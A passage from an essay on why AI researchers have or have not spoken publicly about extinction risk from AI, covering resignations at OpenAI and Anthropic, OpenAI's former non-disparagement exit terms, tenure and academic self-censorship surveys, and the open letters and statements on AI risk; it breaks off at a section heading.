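Google executives, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, signed the extinction-risk statement four weeks later and kept their jobs. So nobody had to leave Google just to say that AI might cause human extinction. But the statement is one sentence long, mentions no company or product, and did not commit its signatories to stop anything, so Hassabis could sign it and keep building AI.

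Giving months of interviews is much harder for an employee than for someone who has left. A reporter can ask whether Google should have released its chatbot or should stop training larger models. An employee who answers candidly makes news about her employer, and refusing to answer may well make news too. Hinton's remark about not scaling AI up before anyone could control it was a criticism of Google's plans, even if he approved of its conduct up to then. He could have signed the statement as an employee, but giving that interview would have been very awkward.

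Some employees already felt free to speak. In June 2024 Joshua Achiam of OpenAI objected to an open letter in which current and former AI company staff asked for a "right to warn". He wrote that everyone who cared about the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI, which OpenAI defines as AI systems generally smarter than humans) had "basically been free to care about it in public, since forever", and that the only red line was sharing confidential information. *OpenAI #8*, a post on the blog thezvi, quotes his remarks but questions whether that was the only red line, and what an OpenAI employee could say before management got angry.

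A stronger test came in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and then briefly at Anthropic, resigned with a public post accusing both companies of acting irresponsibly. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reported that two people still working at Anthropic publicly backed some of his claims. Evan Hubinger, who led its research on making AI systems do what people intend, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who led another team, wrote in a personal capacity that the more senior employees were, the more concerned they were. So by 2026, staff at one company could say much more than a single sentence without leaving. But Anthropic had always presented itself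 as unusually worried about safety, so its employees were contradicting their employer less than a Google researcher would have been in 2023.

### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is the standard account of the choice between leaving an organisation that is getting worse, which he called exit, and staying to complain, which he called voice. Loyalty makes people slower to leave and gives their complaints more time to have an effect. The threat of exit strengthens voice, because managers listen to a complaint partly out of concern that the person making it might leave. After the person leaves, managers have less reason to listen. Hirschman also worried that the people who care most about quality leave first, so the organisation loses its most energetic critics.

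When OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, the vast majority of employees threatened to quit unless he returned, and he was back within five days. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* notes that the company's commercial prospects had made employees' shares worth millions of dollars. The threat worked because nearly everyone made it, and they made it in support of Altman. The staff who worried most about safety were too few to do anything similar.

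Daniel Kokotajlo, who researched AI governance at OpenAI, raised his concerns internally before he resigned in April 2024. He told the New York Times that he had urged Altman to "pivot to safety" in 2023, and that Altman had claimed to agree but little had changed. That August he told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety there were left. He thought those who left had not coordinated but were "sort of individually giving up", and that those who remained had less and less influence. The figures are a former employee's estimate, but they fit Hirschman's fear that an organisation loses its critics just when it needs them.

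Unlike a customer who gives up on a shop, someone who leaves an AI company because she thinks its work might kill everyone cannot escape the result by leaving. Hirschman adjusted his theory for such cases, recognising that a person may stay to prevent something worse and may find it harder to leave as things deteriorate. If she does leave, it makes sense for her to keep fighting the organisation from outside, exchanging her voice with its managers for a louder one with the public.

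Researchers find it easier to voice criticism publicly after they leave, because nobody can fire them and no manager can stop them from publishing. The freedom to publish seems to have been important at OpenAI. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on research about the risks of AGI, with the communications and lobbying staff gaining influence over what was fit to publish. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's team on preparing for AGI, resigned in October 2024 after more than six years. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reports that he complained of increasingly tight limits on what he could say in published research. Brundage also expected people to believe him more readily once he left, since they often dismissed warnings from inside the industry as hype.

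A researcher who leaves may still have other reasons to withhold her concerns. She must keep her former employer's information confidential, as she agreed when she joined. She may need a job at a rival company, whose managers will have noticed how she treated her former employer. She may also own shares that fall in value if her warnings frighten investors or lead to strict regulation.

Andrew Ho still had strong financial ties to the AI industry after he left OpenAI in July 2026. He had about $700,000 in OpenAI shares that he could not legally sell until some time after the company listed on the stock market. In *'I'm just stuck'* (Roytburg, 2026), he said they were a "huge proportion" of his net worth. He was also starting a business that would sell training data to the leading AI companies, so he needed their goodwill. He still said in public that those companies were overvalued. His criticism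 was about money rather than safety, but it suggests that financial ties do not always keep people quiet.

### OpenAI's exit agreement

Until May 2024, OpenAI had much more direct power over people who left. Many employees received more of their pay in equity than in salary. They earned the equity in stages, and naturally assumed that the part they had already earned, known as vested equity, was theirs. But OpenAI was a private company, so they could usually turn it into cash only when the company organised a sale.

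The paperwork OpenAI employees signed on joining required anyone who left to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose even their vested equity. Few of them seem to have thought about this condition. A general release is normally a promise not to sue, but on 17 May, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) revealed that OpenAI's also made leavers promise not to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. They could not even acknowledge that the agreement existed. If they signed and later broke the promise, they could still lose all their vested equity.

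OpenAI also hurried people to sign. In two cases that Vox examined, departing employees had seven days to sign, although the original paperwork allowed 60. When one employee asked for another week, a representative replied that the agreement required a signature within seven days. When another asked for two more weeks to review the documents, a representative answered that not signing "could impact your equity". Most departing employees signed, but one refused the first version and sought legal advice. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his equity and told him instead that he would be unable to take part in future sales, which would have left him with shares he could not turn into money.

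The secrecy made the ban on criticism more effective. If a former employee says she has promised not to comment, listeners know not to read much into her silence. People who left OpenAI could not disclose their promise, so outsiders and current staff could easily mistake their silence for contentment. This was likely to produce pluralistic ignorance, since each unhappy leaver would see the others apparently leaving happy.

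OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the provision dated from 2019, so it applied to people who left before and during the 2023 wave. They could still sign the extinction-risk statement, which criticised no company. But if a former OpenAI researcher never criticised the company in those years, we can infer very little from that about what they thought of it.

OpenAI backed down within a week. After Piper's article appeared, a spokesperson told her that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if someone refused to sign. The next day Altman apologised and wrote that he "did not know this was happening". Gizmodo then reported that leaked documents containing the threats carried the signatures of Altman and other executives. His ignorance is hard to believe because the documents gave the company power over its staff's property, even though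 executives sign many documents without reading them closely.

On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity if they spoke out, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It also removed the non-disparagement clause from its exit papers and released most former employees from it. The exceptions were those with mutual agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them.

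OpenAI still controlled who could take part in share sales, though it said that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price as everyone else. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post written soon afterwards, pointed out that few people had publicly confirmed that OpenAI had released them. Its title refers to a possible remedy, in which a person announces that she has signed no secret non-disparagement agreement and takes the announcement down if she ever signs one. Readers can then learn of the agreement without her breaking it.

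### What Kokotajlo stood to lose

Kokotajlo refused to sign before any of this was public. TIME put the equity he risked at about $2 million. He wrote online that it was probably at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth, and confirmed to a reader that the total included the equity. If $2 million was 85 per cent, the family had about $350,000 besides the equity.

OpenAI might not have carried out the threat. Let p be the probability that it would. The expected loss was then p × $2 million, or $1 million if the chances were even. That understates how bad the gamble was, because a loss hurts more when it takes most of what a family owns. Economists often allow for this by assuming that every doubling of a person's wealth is worth the same to them. On that assumption, refusing to sign was as good as having, for certain, a total wealth in millions of dollars of

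2.35^(1 − p) × 0.35^p

With even chances, this comes to about 0.91, so the gamble was as bad for him as a certain loss of $1.4 million, about 60 per cent of everything the family had. For a colleague with $20 million in other savings, the same threat to $2 million of equity would have been as bad as a certain loss of just over $1 million, less than 5 per cent of her wealth. The same contract was therefore much more effective at silencing people who were not already rich, who would mostly have been younger.

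In return, he could give his opinion of OpenAI, but he still owed the company confidentiality and could not reveal its secrets. He wrote at the time that he was not yet sure what he wanted to say, was a little scared of media attention, and did not know whether the sacrifice was worth it. He now had the option to criticise OpenAI later, if he came to think he should. In June he explained that he and his wife had decided his freedom to speak up in the future was more important than the equity.

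He apparently kept his equity, since OpenAI later promised not to cancel anyone's, but he could not have counted on that when he refused. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) attributes the company's retreat to media coverage and says that the law offered him little protection. The paper argues for a stronger law, but the speed of the retreat after Piper's article supports its claim about media coverage.

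Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in 2024, also refused to sign. He says that he was about to qualify for nearly $1 million in equity and that the company offered it to him if he signed. That was at least a payment for silence, as thezvi pointed out, whereas Kokotajlo would have been signing to keep what he had already earned.

The sums have grown since May 2024, when OpenAI was worth about $80 billion. By September 2026 it was reportedly hoping to go public at a valuation of more than $1 trillion. At that valuation, a stake worth $2 million in May 2024 would be worth about $25 million, less any dilution from new shares. Even without a threat in the contract, this gives an employee a strong reason to stay until the shares vest and to avoid damaging the company afterwards.

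### Resignations from 2024 to 2026

Jan Leike jointly led OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which studied how to control AI systems far more capable than people. He resigned in May 2024 along with its other leader, Ilya Sutskever. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI safely, while Leike wrote only "I resigned". A few days later, on the day Piper's article came out, Leike added that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had not yet released anyone from the exit agreement, so presumably he had not signed it or was prepared to break it. He gave up leading a team that OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power, though Aschenbrenner says the company broke this promise. Leike soon joined Anthropic, where he could continue similar work.

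Brundage left five months after OpenAI changed its terms, and much more amicably. He wrote in a post that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI, and that OpenAI's leaders would probably not dispute this. Altman had commented on a draft. The company offered Brundage funding, computing power and early access to its models. He had not decided whether to accept, because the offer would help him stay informed but might compromise his independence or make people think it had.

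Two further researchers resigned on 9 February 2026, and neither was mainly warning about extinction. Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years at OpenAI, left on the day it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* explains that she feared the company would use the medical, personal and religious confidences in people's chats to manipulate them, though she did not consider advertising wrong in itself. Within two days she said so in the New York Times and compared OpenAI's course to Facebook's. This is good evidence that people leaving OpenAI could criticise it by then. *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of "Facebook" path* (Edwards, 2026) reports that she also had a fellowship at Harvard, so she was not giving up her whole career.

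Mrinank Sharma, who had led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote in his resignation letter that "the world is in peril". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk* quotes him as blaming "a whole series of interconnected crises" as well as AI and biological weapons. He wrote of constant pressure to set aside what mattered most, but he planned to become "invisible" and study poetry. He gave up a senior post in his field and made little use of the freedom he gained. Tech Brew's *One exit after another*, an article about that week's departures, complained of employees who "gesture vaguely at existential concerns on X before disappearing into the sunset". That is harsh on someone who may simply have had enough, but his letter was too general for policymakers to act on.

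Coxon said more, and he gave up Anthropic shares by leaving. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left after four months, two months before any of the shares would have vested. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain by raising Anthropic's valuation. This answered an old suspicion that people in the industry talk about the end of the world to make their products sound powerful. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had attacked OpenAI too.

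These resignations drew audiences of very different sizes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that Leike's post received 6.1 million views, Sharma's about 1 million in two days, and Coxon's more than 100 million within days. He doubts that Coxon's argument was new, and suggests that public anger about data centres had made people more willing to listen. Views are a crude measure, since one person can account for several. If Lichtenberg is right, though, resigning lets researchers speak but does not ensure that people pay attention.

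### How much does a resignation prove?

Researchers who leave an AI company know things that outsiders do not, but their knowledge goes out of date quickly. OpenAI said that on 28 August 2026 it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. Anyone who left OpenAI that July would have no first-hand knowledge of how that model behaved. Confidentiality also often prevents a former researcher from showing the evidence for her judgement, even when it is recent, so the public has to take her word for it.

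A researcher who leaves an AI company may not have seen anything terrible there, though people may suppose that she did. Coxon worried that pressure to race would make Anthropic compromise safety in future, but he told Axios that he had not seen it do so to keep up with its competitors. His worry was a forecast, and someone still at the company or outside it might make an equally good one.

Some researchers who leave have interests of their own. Sutskever founded a new AI company, and Leike joined one of OpenAI's main competitors. Others may have grievances. Meyer speculated that Brundage left partly because new senior staff had taken over much of his work, although Brundage did not mention this. Such motives make a resignation weaker evidence of concern than it appears, but they do not make the warnings false, and someone who believed OpenAI was careless would have good reason to join a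 company they thought more careful. Giving up a large sum of money to leave is better evidence that a researcher is sincere, though not that they are right.

People who resign publicly do not represent everyone else. Kokotajlo suspected that many of his departing colleagues shared his reasons but could not speak for all of them. Some of those who stayed were less worried. Others thought they could do more good inside, and Brundage himself encouraged people to keep joining OpenAI, provided they took their influence on its culture seriously. Counting resignations therefore cannot show how many people at a company are afraid of what it is building.

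The date of a resignation is also a poor guide to when the researcher began to worry. Kokotajlo told Goldman that he had started to think about leaving before the board fired Altman in November 2023, and that he should have "just done it". He left about five months after the firing.

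## Do tenure and seniority make it safer to speak?

Daniel Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth for the freedom to criticise OpenAI, which a tenured professor seems to have already. Tenure is a permanent appointment that a university can end only for a serious reason, such as misconduct or a financial emergency. In the United States, an assistant professor usually works for several years before her colleagues vote on whether to grant her tenure. If she gets it, she normally becomes an associate professor, and she may later become a full professor.

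### What tenure leaves exposed

Tenure protects a professor's post and salary. It doesn't oblige anyone to fund her research, lend her computers, hire her students or respect her.

The climate scientist James Hansen lost funding but kept his job after publishing a paper in 1981 on the likely effects of burning fossil fuels. In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise*, Hansen (2007) recalls that the US Department of Energy then reversed a decision to fund his group's research, and criticised parts of the paper at a workshop and in print. He was a government scientist at NASA, not a tenured professor, and still worked there in 2007. This is his own account, and the department may have sincerely thought the paper was weak.

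AI academics also depend on technology companies. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) compare these companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. They argue that the money helps the companies look socially responsible, influence universities' decisions and individual scientists' research plans, and find receptive academics they can use. Some AI professors also work for the companies, and university tenure does not protect those jobs. When they signed the extinction-risk statement, Samuel Bowman had posts at New York University and Anthropic, and Elad Hazan at Princeton and Google DeepMind.

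The comparison with tobacco partly fails for extinction risk, because tobacco companies wanted scientists to doubt that smoking was dangerous, whereas the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the extinction-risk statement. A professor who relied on Google's money was therefore unlikely to annoy Google by signing it too. She had more reason to hesitate before signing the pause letter, which asked the companies to stop work, or criticizing a particular product. Several staff of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded research on AI risk, also signed the statement, so an academic who hoped for a grant from the foundation might have preferred to keep her doubts about the danger to herself.

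### Do tenured academics censor themselves less?

No one seems to have surveyed AI researchers on this question, so the best evidence comes from other fields. For *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues (2024) interviewed 41 scholars about which conclusions were taboo in their field, then chose ten, mostly about sex, race and discrimination. In late 2021 they invited 4,603 psychology professors at 133 leading American universities to take an anonymous survey, and 470 did. For each conclusion, the professors rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that it was true and how reluctant they would be to share their beliefs about it in settings such as a conference.

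Tenured professors were about as reluctant to share their views as untenured professors, with average reluctance scores of 40.0 and 40.6. They were also about as afraid of the consequences, even of being fired. The professors' average ratings of the risks of sharing their views suggest why the two groups differed so little.

| Feared consequence | Average perceived risk (0–100) |
|---|---|
| Attacks on social media | 64 |
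| Ostracism by some peers | 55 |
| Stigma or insulting labels | 53 |
| Bias in publishing, promotion, grants and so on | 45 |
| Harm to students and colleagues by association | 41 |
| Student boycotts | 41 |
| Disciplinary action | 32 |
| Physical threats | 27 |
| Being fired | 18 |

Tenure protects people well against the last of these and partly against disciplinary action, but hardly at all against the others. The professors were much more worried about harming their students and colleagues than about losing their own jobs. A tenured professor who works with doctoral students may therefore stay quiet to protect them.

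Some of the fear may have been exaggerated. The professors' average support for ostracizing a scholar who had published one of the most taboo kinds of conclusion was only 15 out of 100. Clark and colleagues suggest that a vocal minority may have made the field look more hostile than it was, which would be pluralistic ignorance. But the professors rated the risk of ostracism by "some peers", and that fear is accurate even if only a minority would ostracize them.

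About 90 per cent of those invited to take the survey did not, and people who censor themselves may be especially likely to ignore a survey about self-censorship. With only about 100 untenured respondents, the survey could also have missed a real difference of around six points in average reluctance between tenured and untenured professors. Colleagues vote on tenure, so people who are outspoken early may be less likely to get it, and those who do get it have had years of practice at being careful. Tenure could therefore make each person somewhat bolder without making tenured professors bolder than untenured ones.

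*Silence in the Classroom* (Honeycutt, 2024), a much larger survey of 6,269 academics at 55 American institutions, did find a difference. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), which campaigns for free speech, collected the answers. Untenured staff were more likely to censor themselves in every professional setting the survey covered. One Cornell professor recalled speaking up in a meeting and then being advised by a senior colleague to keep quiet for the sake of the coming tenure vote. But the gap was modest. FIRE puts it at nine percentage points for hiding political views and five for self-censorship in emails or class discussions. Political opinion made far more difference. About 55 per cent of conservatives said they at least occasionally hid their political views to keep their jobs, against 17 per cent of liberals. Academics' willingness to speak seems to depend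 much more on how unwelcome their opinions are among colleagues than on whether those colleagues can dismiss them.

The widest differences by rank come from a November 2023 survey of Middle East scholars, conducted weeks after the start of the Israel-Gaza war. The University of Maryland's published results for those working in the United States show that 98 per cent of assistant professors, 95 per cent of graduate students, 88 per cent of associate professors and 76 per cent of full professors felt a need to censor themselves on the Israeli-Palestinian issue. Lynch and Telhami (2024), in *The Middle East Scholars Barometer*, acknowledge that the 936 respondents chose to take part and were not a random sample. Older scholars may also have held different opinions and had less to hide.

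Tenure may have mattered more for the American respondents, because about four in ten of them cited fear of discipline by university administrators, which tenure partly prevents. The psychologists mainly feared their peers. Before 2023, AI researchers who worried about extinction were more like the psychologists. They expected ridicule and lost respect, and there is no sign that universities threatened to discipline them, so tenure probably gave them only a little extra freedom to speak.

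Even in Middle East studies, most full professors felt the need to be careful. Politics could also make them more careful, even if their contracts stayed the same. The University of Maryland reported that when the same researchers repeated the survey in early 2025, 61 per cent of respondents felt a greater need to censor themselves since Donald Trump had returned to office.

### Seniority

Associate and full professors in the United States usually both have tenure, yet in the Middle East survey full professors were 12 points less likely than associate professors to feel a need to self-censor. That gap is slightly larger than the 10-point gap between assistant and associate professors, so something other than job security apparently makes senior people freer to speak.

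One candidate is the length of the career that remains. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a probability p that speaking out will damage her reputation, which would cost her an amount L in each of the T years before she retires. Her expected loss is

p × L × T

If speaking out has an even chance of cutting a researcher's income by a tenth for the rest of her career, her expected loss is 1.75 years' pay at age 30, with 35 years left to work, and three months' pay at age 60, with five years left. A tenured professor's salary cannot fall to nothing, which limits the size of the cut, but her age determines how long it lasts. A retired professor has no future salary to lose, although she may still care about her reputation.

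Senior researchers also have a record of past work, which makes them harder to dismiss as cranks. When a doctoral student predicts disaster, her colleagues have little else to judge her by. Geoffrey Hinton had a Turing Award and decades of influential papers, so people who thought he was wrong about extinction still had to take him seriously.

Reputation can also make people more cautious. Clark and colleagues suggest that tenured professors may fear damage to their reputations as much as junior ones do because they have put more time into academic life and are more deeply embedded in it. A famous scientist has more reputation to lose, even if she has less time left to live with the damage.

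Seniority also makes it safer to express scepticism about AI risk. Yann LeCun, who did not sign the extinction-risk statement, could publicly disagree with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio without anyone thinking he didn't understand neural networks. He worked for Meta, whose leaders had not signed either, so his employer gave him no reason to hide his doubts. A new doctoral student who thought the warnings were nonsense in June 2023 might well have kept quiet, because speaking up would have meant contradicting two of the most famous people in her field.

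### Reticence among climate scientists

An older example comes from climate science, where experts with secure posts seem to have said less than they believed. In the late 1980s, Hansen told the US Congress that greenhouse gases had already begun to warm the world. Scientists at a conference in Amherst, Massachusetts, criticised him. But some of them told the journalist Richard Kerr that if there were a secret ballot, most people there would say the warming had probably arrived. They said it bothered them that a scientist was telling Congress "things that we are reluctant to say ourselves".

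This is very close to Timur Kuran's distinction between private and public preferences, and the remarks were made at the time. But they are only a few participants' guesses about everyone else, and Hansen quotes them to support his own argument. He faced the same difficulty years later, when a lawyer in a case about car emissions asked him to name one glaciologist who publicly agreed that sea level was likely to rise by more than a metre this century. He could not immediately think of one, though he had sensed deep concern in private conversations and emails.

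Hansen blamed what he called the "John Mercer effect". In 1978 the glaciologist John Mercer warned that global warming could break up the West Antarctic ice sheet and raise sea level by several metres. Hansen noticed that scientists who called the paper alarmist seemed more authoritative than Mercer, and he believed that those who urged caution had more success getting research funding. He admitted he could not prove this.

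Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, looked for excessive caution in the forecasts themselves. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses the research for governments, projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. The panel's temperature forecasts were more accurate, and its first report had predicted too much warming. Brysse and colleagues concluded that scientists tend towards "erring on the side of least drama". They thought fear of being called alarmist might contribute, but put more weight on the values of science. In their view, scientists prize restraint and detachment, so they demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one.

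If they are right, tenure would not help much. A professor who holds back a frightening conclusion because she thinks good scientists should be restrained will do the same after she gets tenure. She may not think of it as self-censorship. When critics complained that the climate panel had left possible rapid ice-sheet collapse out of its forecasts, the glaciologist Richard Alley replied that its authors "don't know enough to give an answer". That may have been excessive caution or an accurate description of what they knew.

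Some climate researchers reject the claim that their field badly underestimated climate change. Reviewing a newspaper article that made the claim, Alexis Berg of Harvard told Science Feedback that scientists had made broadly consistent projections since at least the 1980s. Even if climate scientists were too cautious about sea level, it would not follow that AI researchers were too cautious about extinction. Glaciologists had measurements of melting ice, but an AI researcher before 2023 had to reason about machines that did not exist, so she had better grounds under the same scientific norms to say nothing.

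### What held Bengio back?

Tenure and seniority were not enough to make Bengio speak early about AI risk. He was a tenured professor, the founder of a large institute and one of the most cited computer scientists in the world. In an August 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he described what had held him back.

He wrote mostly about his own psychology, and did not mention a lost grant, a threat from his university or a warning from a company. He had built his career and identity on the idea that his work was good for humanity, and he told TIME that realising it might be catastrophic was "very challenging psychologically". He had read a draft of Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* around 2019 and understood the argument, but had not "fully digested what it meant emotionally" for himself. He went on with his research, "somehow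 looking the other way".

The obstacles he described were partly social. He wrote that it is difficult to accept that one has been wrong "in the eyes of others" as well as one's own. This difficulty applied to him because he had played down worries about AI risk on the radio. He called the arguments on social media "terribly polarizing" and asked people not to ridicule others' views as science fiction, as he had once done. He also found that speaking out could lead to misquotation. On 31 May 2023 the BBC ran a headline claiming he felt "lost" over his life's work, which he says he never told anyone.

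Bengio mostly described avoiding an argument that might have made him afraid. He was not hiding a settled fear, so most of his account does not fit falsification or self-censorship. An anonymous survey might have missed this, because he could sincerely have answered that the danger was remote. Seniority can make such avoidance worse. A student who decides that AI research is dangerous can choose another topic, but Bengio, whose career began in 1986, had to reconsider almost forty years of work.

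He wrote this account after the fact, though he dates his change of mind to just a few months earlier. He admitted that his thinking was probably still biased. His explanation is also a little convenient, since readers will forgive a painful struggle with his conscience more readily than a failure to take a student's argument seriously. But if he had received professional threats, he had nothing obvious to gain by leaving them out.

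### Who signed the extinction-risk statement?

Hinton, by then an emeritus professor, is first on the list of signatories, and Bengio is second. The first assistant professor listed, Xianyuan Zhan of Tsinghua University in Beijing, is sixteenth. The organisers chose the order, so the famous names at the top are better evidence of whom they wanted readers to notice than of who was willing to sign.

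In October 2024, the Center for AI Safety's full online list of signatories included roughly 84 full professors, 16 emeritus or retired professors, 23 associate professors and 36 assistant professors among the people the center classed as AI scientists. Dozens more worked at AI companies and had no tenure. Many of these were ordinary research scientists and engineers at Google DeepMind, whose chief executive had signed. Felix Juefei Xu, a research scientist at Meta AI, signed although Meta's leaders had not.

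About 77 per cent of the professors on the list were tenured, if associate, full and emeritus professors all count as tenured. Clark and colleagues used the same rule and counted 74 per cent of their psychologists as tenured. By this rough measure, the list was not unusually senior. The comparison could mislead, because AI departments may employ a larger share of junior staff than psychology departments, and academic titles mean different things in different countries.

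The list cannot show whether tenure made people more willing to sign, because nobody outside the Center for AI Safety knows how many people of each rank it asked. The 36 assistant professors who signed would be a clear majority if it asked 60, but only 6 per cent if it asked 600. The Center verified signatures by email or personal contact, but its press release did not include a count of refusals. Even that count would not explain why people declined, since they might have been afraid, unconvinced or too busy to reply.

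The list shows that some untenured academics were willing to sign a warning of extinction. They signed alongside Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three leading companies, which was presumably much less frightening than signing alone. Their signatures therefore don't show that an assistant professor could safely have given the same warning by herself a year earlier.

### Doctoral students

None of the AI scientists on the list are identified as students. That may reflect whom the organisers invited or chose to display, so it does not show that students were too frightened to sign. But students have neither tenure nor seniority, and they need jobs soon. In the Middle East survey, graduate students in particular reported keeping quiet to protect their job prospects. Doctoral students had described a similar worry to Marius Hobbhahn before 2023.

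Students may also have more to fear from their peers than from their professors. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists*, a 2023 review by Clark and others, cites surveys in which 43 per cent of doctoral students supported campaigns to dismiss scholars who reported controversial findings, compared with 9 to 25 per cent of academics. Most of these findings were ones that might harm vulnerable groups, and a warning about AI is unlikely to provoke the same anger.

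For most students, the supervisor matters more than anyone else, because she writes their references and often pays for their research. A supervisor's change of mind can therefore do more for a student's freedom to speak than any protection the university offers. David Krueger was contradicting Bengio when he sided with the alarmists in 2015, but a student in Montreal who said the same in the summer of 2023 would have been agreeing with Bengio.

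## What does a joint statement do that a single warning cannot?

As a student, David Krueger argued with Yoshua Bengio about the dangers of AI. He told the Canadian parliamentary committee that he had talked about the subject at every opportunity for over a decade. On his own, he had mostly met with mockery or polite indifference. In 2023, while teaching at Cambridge, he proposed a one-sentence statement on extinction, short enough for people who disagreed about almost everything else to sign. Hundreds of people signed it, including Bengio.

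Who signs an open letter depends heavily on what it asks for. Four texts, published between 2015 and 2025, asked for very different things.

### Four open texts

The first letter came out of a private conference on the future of AI, which the Future of Life Institute held in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, reported that Elon Musk and dozens of other signatories attended, which means that many of them had already met in person. The letter appeared about a week later, on 11 January, with the names of over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015).

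The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) asked only for more research on making AI reliable and useful. It mentioned "potential pitfalls" but not extinction. A signature on this letter is almost no evidence that someone was worried, because people with very different views signed it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned of extinction for years, signed, and so did Yann LeCun. Oren Etzioni, who likened such warnings to weavers' attacks on looms, also signed. So did Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, who told the New Yorker in 2023 that he had never once worried about the technology. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio signed too, though Bengio was playing down the danger on the radio at about that time. Three graduate students were among the prominent signatories, which suggests that signing was safe.

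The Future of Life Institute's pause letter of March 2023 asked for much more. It called on every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. It also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, and legal liability for harm caused by AI. Each demand gave sympathetic readers another possible reason not to sign. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) noted that no executives of the major AI companies had supported the letter, although the heads of two smaller ones, Stability AI and Conjecture, had.

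Two months later, the extinction-risk statement called only for the world to treat the risk as a priority, without proposing a pause, law or regulator. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it.

So far, more of the industry's leaders have signed the texts that asked for less. But the Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 asked for the most and collected the most signatures overall. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signatories on the first day, including Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist.

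| Text | What it asked for | Heads of leading AI companies | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, January 2015 | More research on robust and beneficial AI | Demis Hassabis of DeepMind (OpenAI and Anthropic did not yet exist) | Over 70 at release; 11,251 eventually |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A halt of at least six months to training the most powerful systems | None from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic | Over 1,100 in the first week; 27,565 by 5 May 2023 |
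| Extinction-risk statement, May 2023 | Global priority for reducing the risk | All three | Over 350 at release; over 500 later |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | A ban on superintelligence, with conditions for lifting it | None of the three among the names announced | Over 700 at release; 134,015 by September 2026 |

The totals mostly reflect publicity and whether the public could sign. It is more useful to look at the people who would have had to change what they were doing. A ban on superintelligence would require nothing of Bannon, but it would force Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to abandon his plans. The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* named Emad Mostaque, formerly of Stability AI, among the company executives who had signed, and said that some researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had too.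 It did not name Altman, Hassabis or Dario Amodei of Anthropic. So asking for less does widen support, at least among the people the request would bind.

A short demand can also omit the hard question of how to carry it out. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reports that the policy writer Dean Ball and others criticised the 2025 statement for not explaining how a ban would work. The blogger Scott Alexander and others replied that agreement on the goal can motivate people to work out the details. That seems right, but the signatories may disagree about the details once someone works them out.

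### What breadth hides

The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the extinction-risk statement, and the headlines surprised him. He does not believe that AI could cause human extinction. He wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that the danger is similar to that of pandemics and nuclear war, "a risk worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over". He had thought the statement meant the same thing.

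He evidently gave more weight to the second half of the sentence than to the word "extinction". Few signatories can have misread it so badly, but even those who read it correctly could differ almost as much. The sentence gives no probability, no date and no account of how the extinction would happen. A researcher who puts the chance at one in two can sign it, and so can one who puts it at one in a thousand, since even that chance of losing everyone is terrible. They may also fear different things, such as a terrorist with an AI-designed virus or a machine that nobody can switch off. The Columbia Journalism Review attributed the sentence's brevity to disagreement about what the threat was and how to stop it.

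A commenter on *Statement on AI Extinction*, the announcement on the forum LessWrong, suggested asking the signatories to rate the probability of each danger on a list. The public would have learned far more about what the signatories believed. But fewer people would probably have signed, because some who were willing to call preventing extinction a priority would not have wanted to defend a number.

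### How the organisers gathered the names

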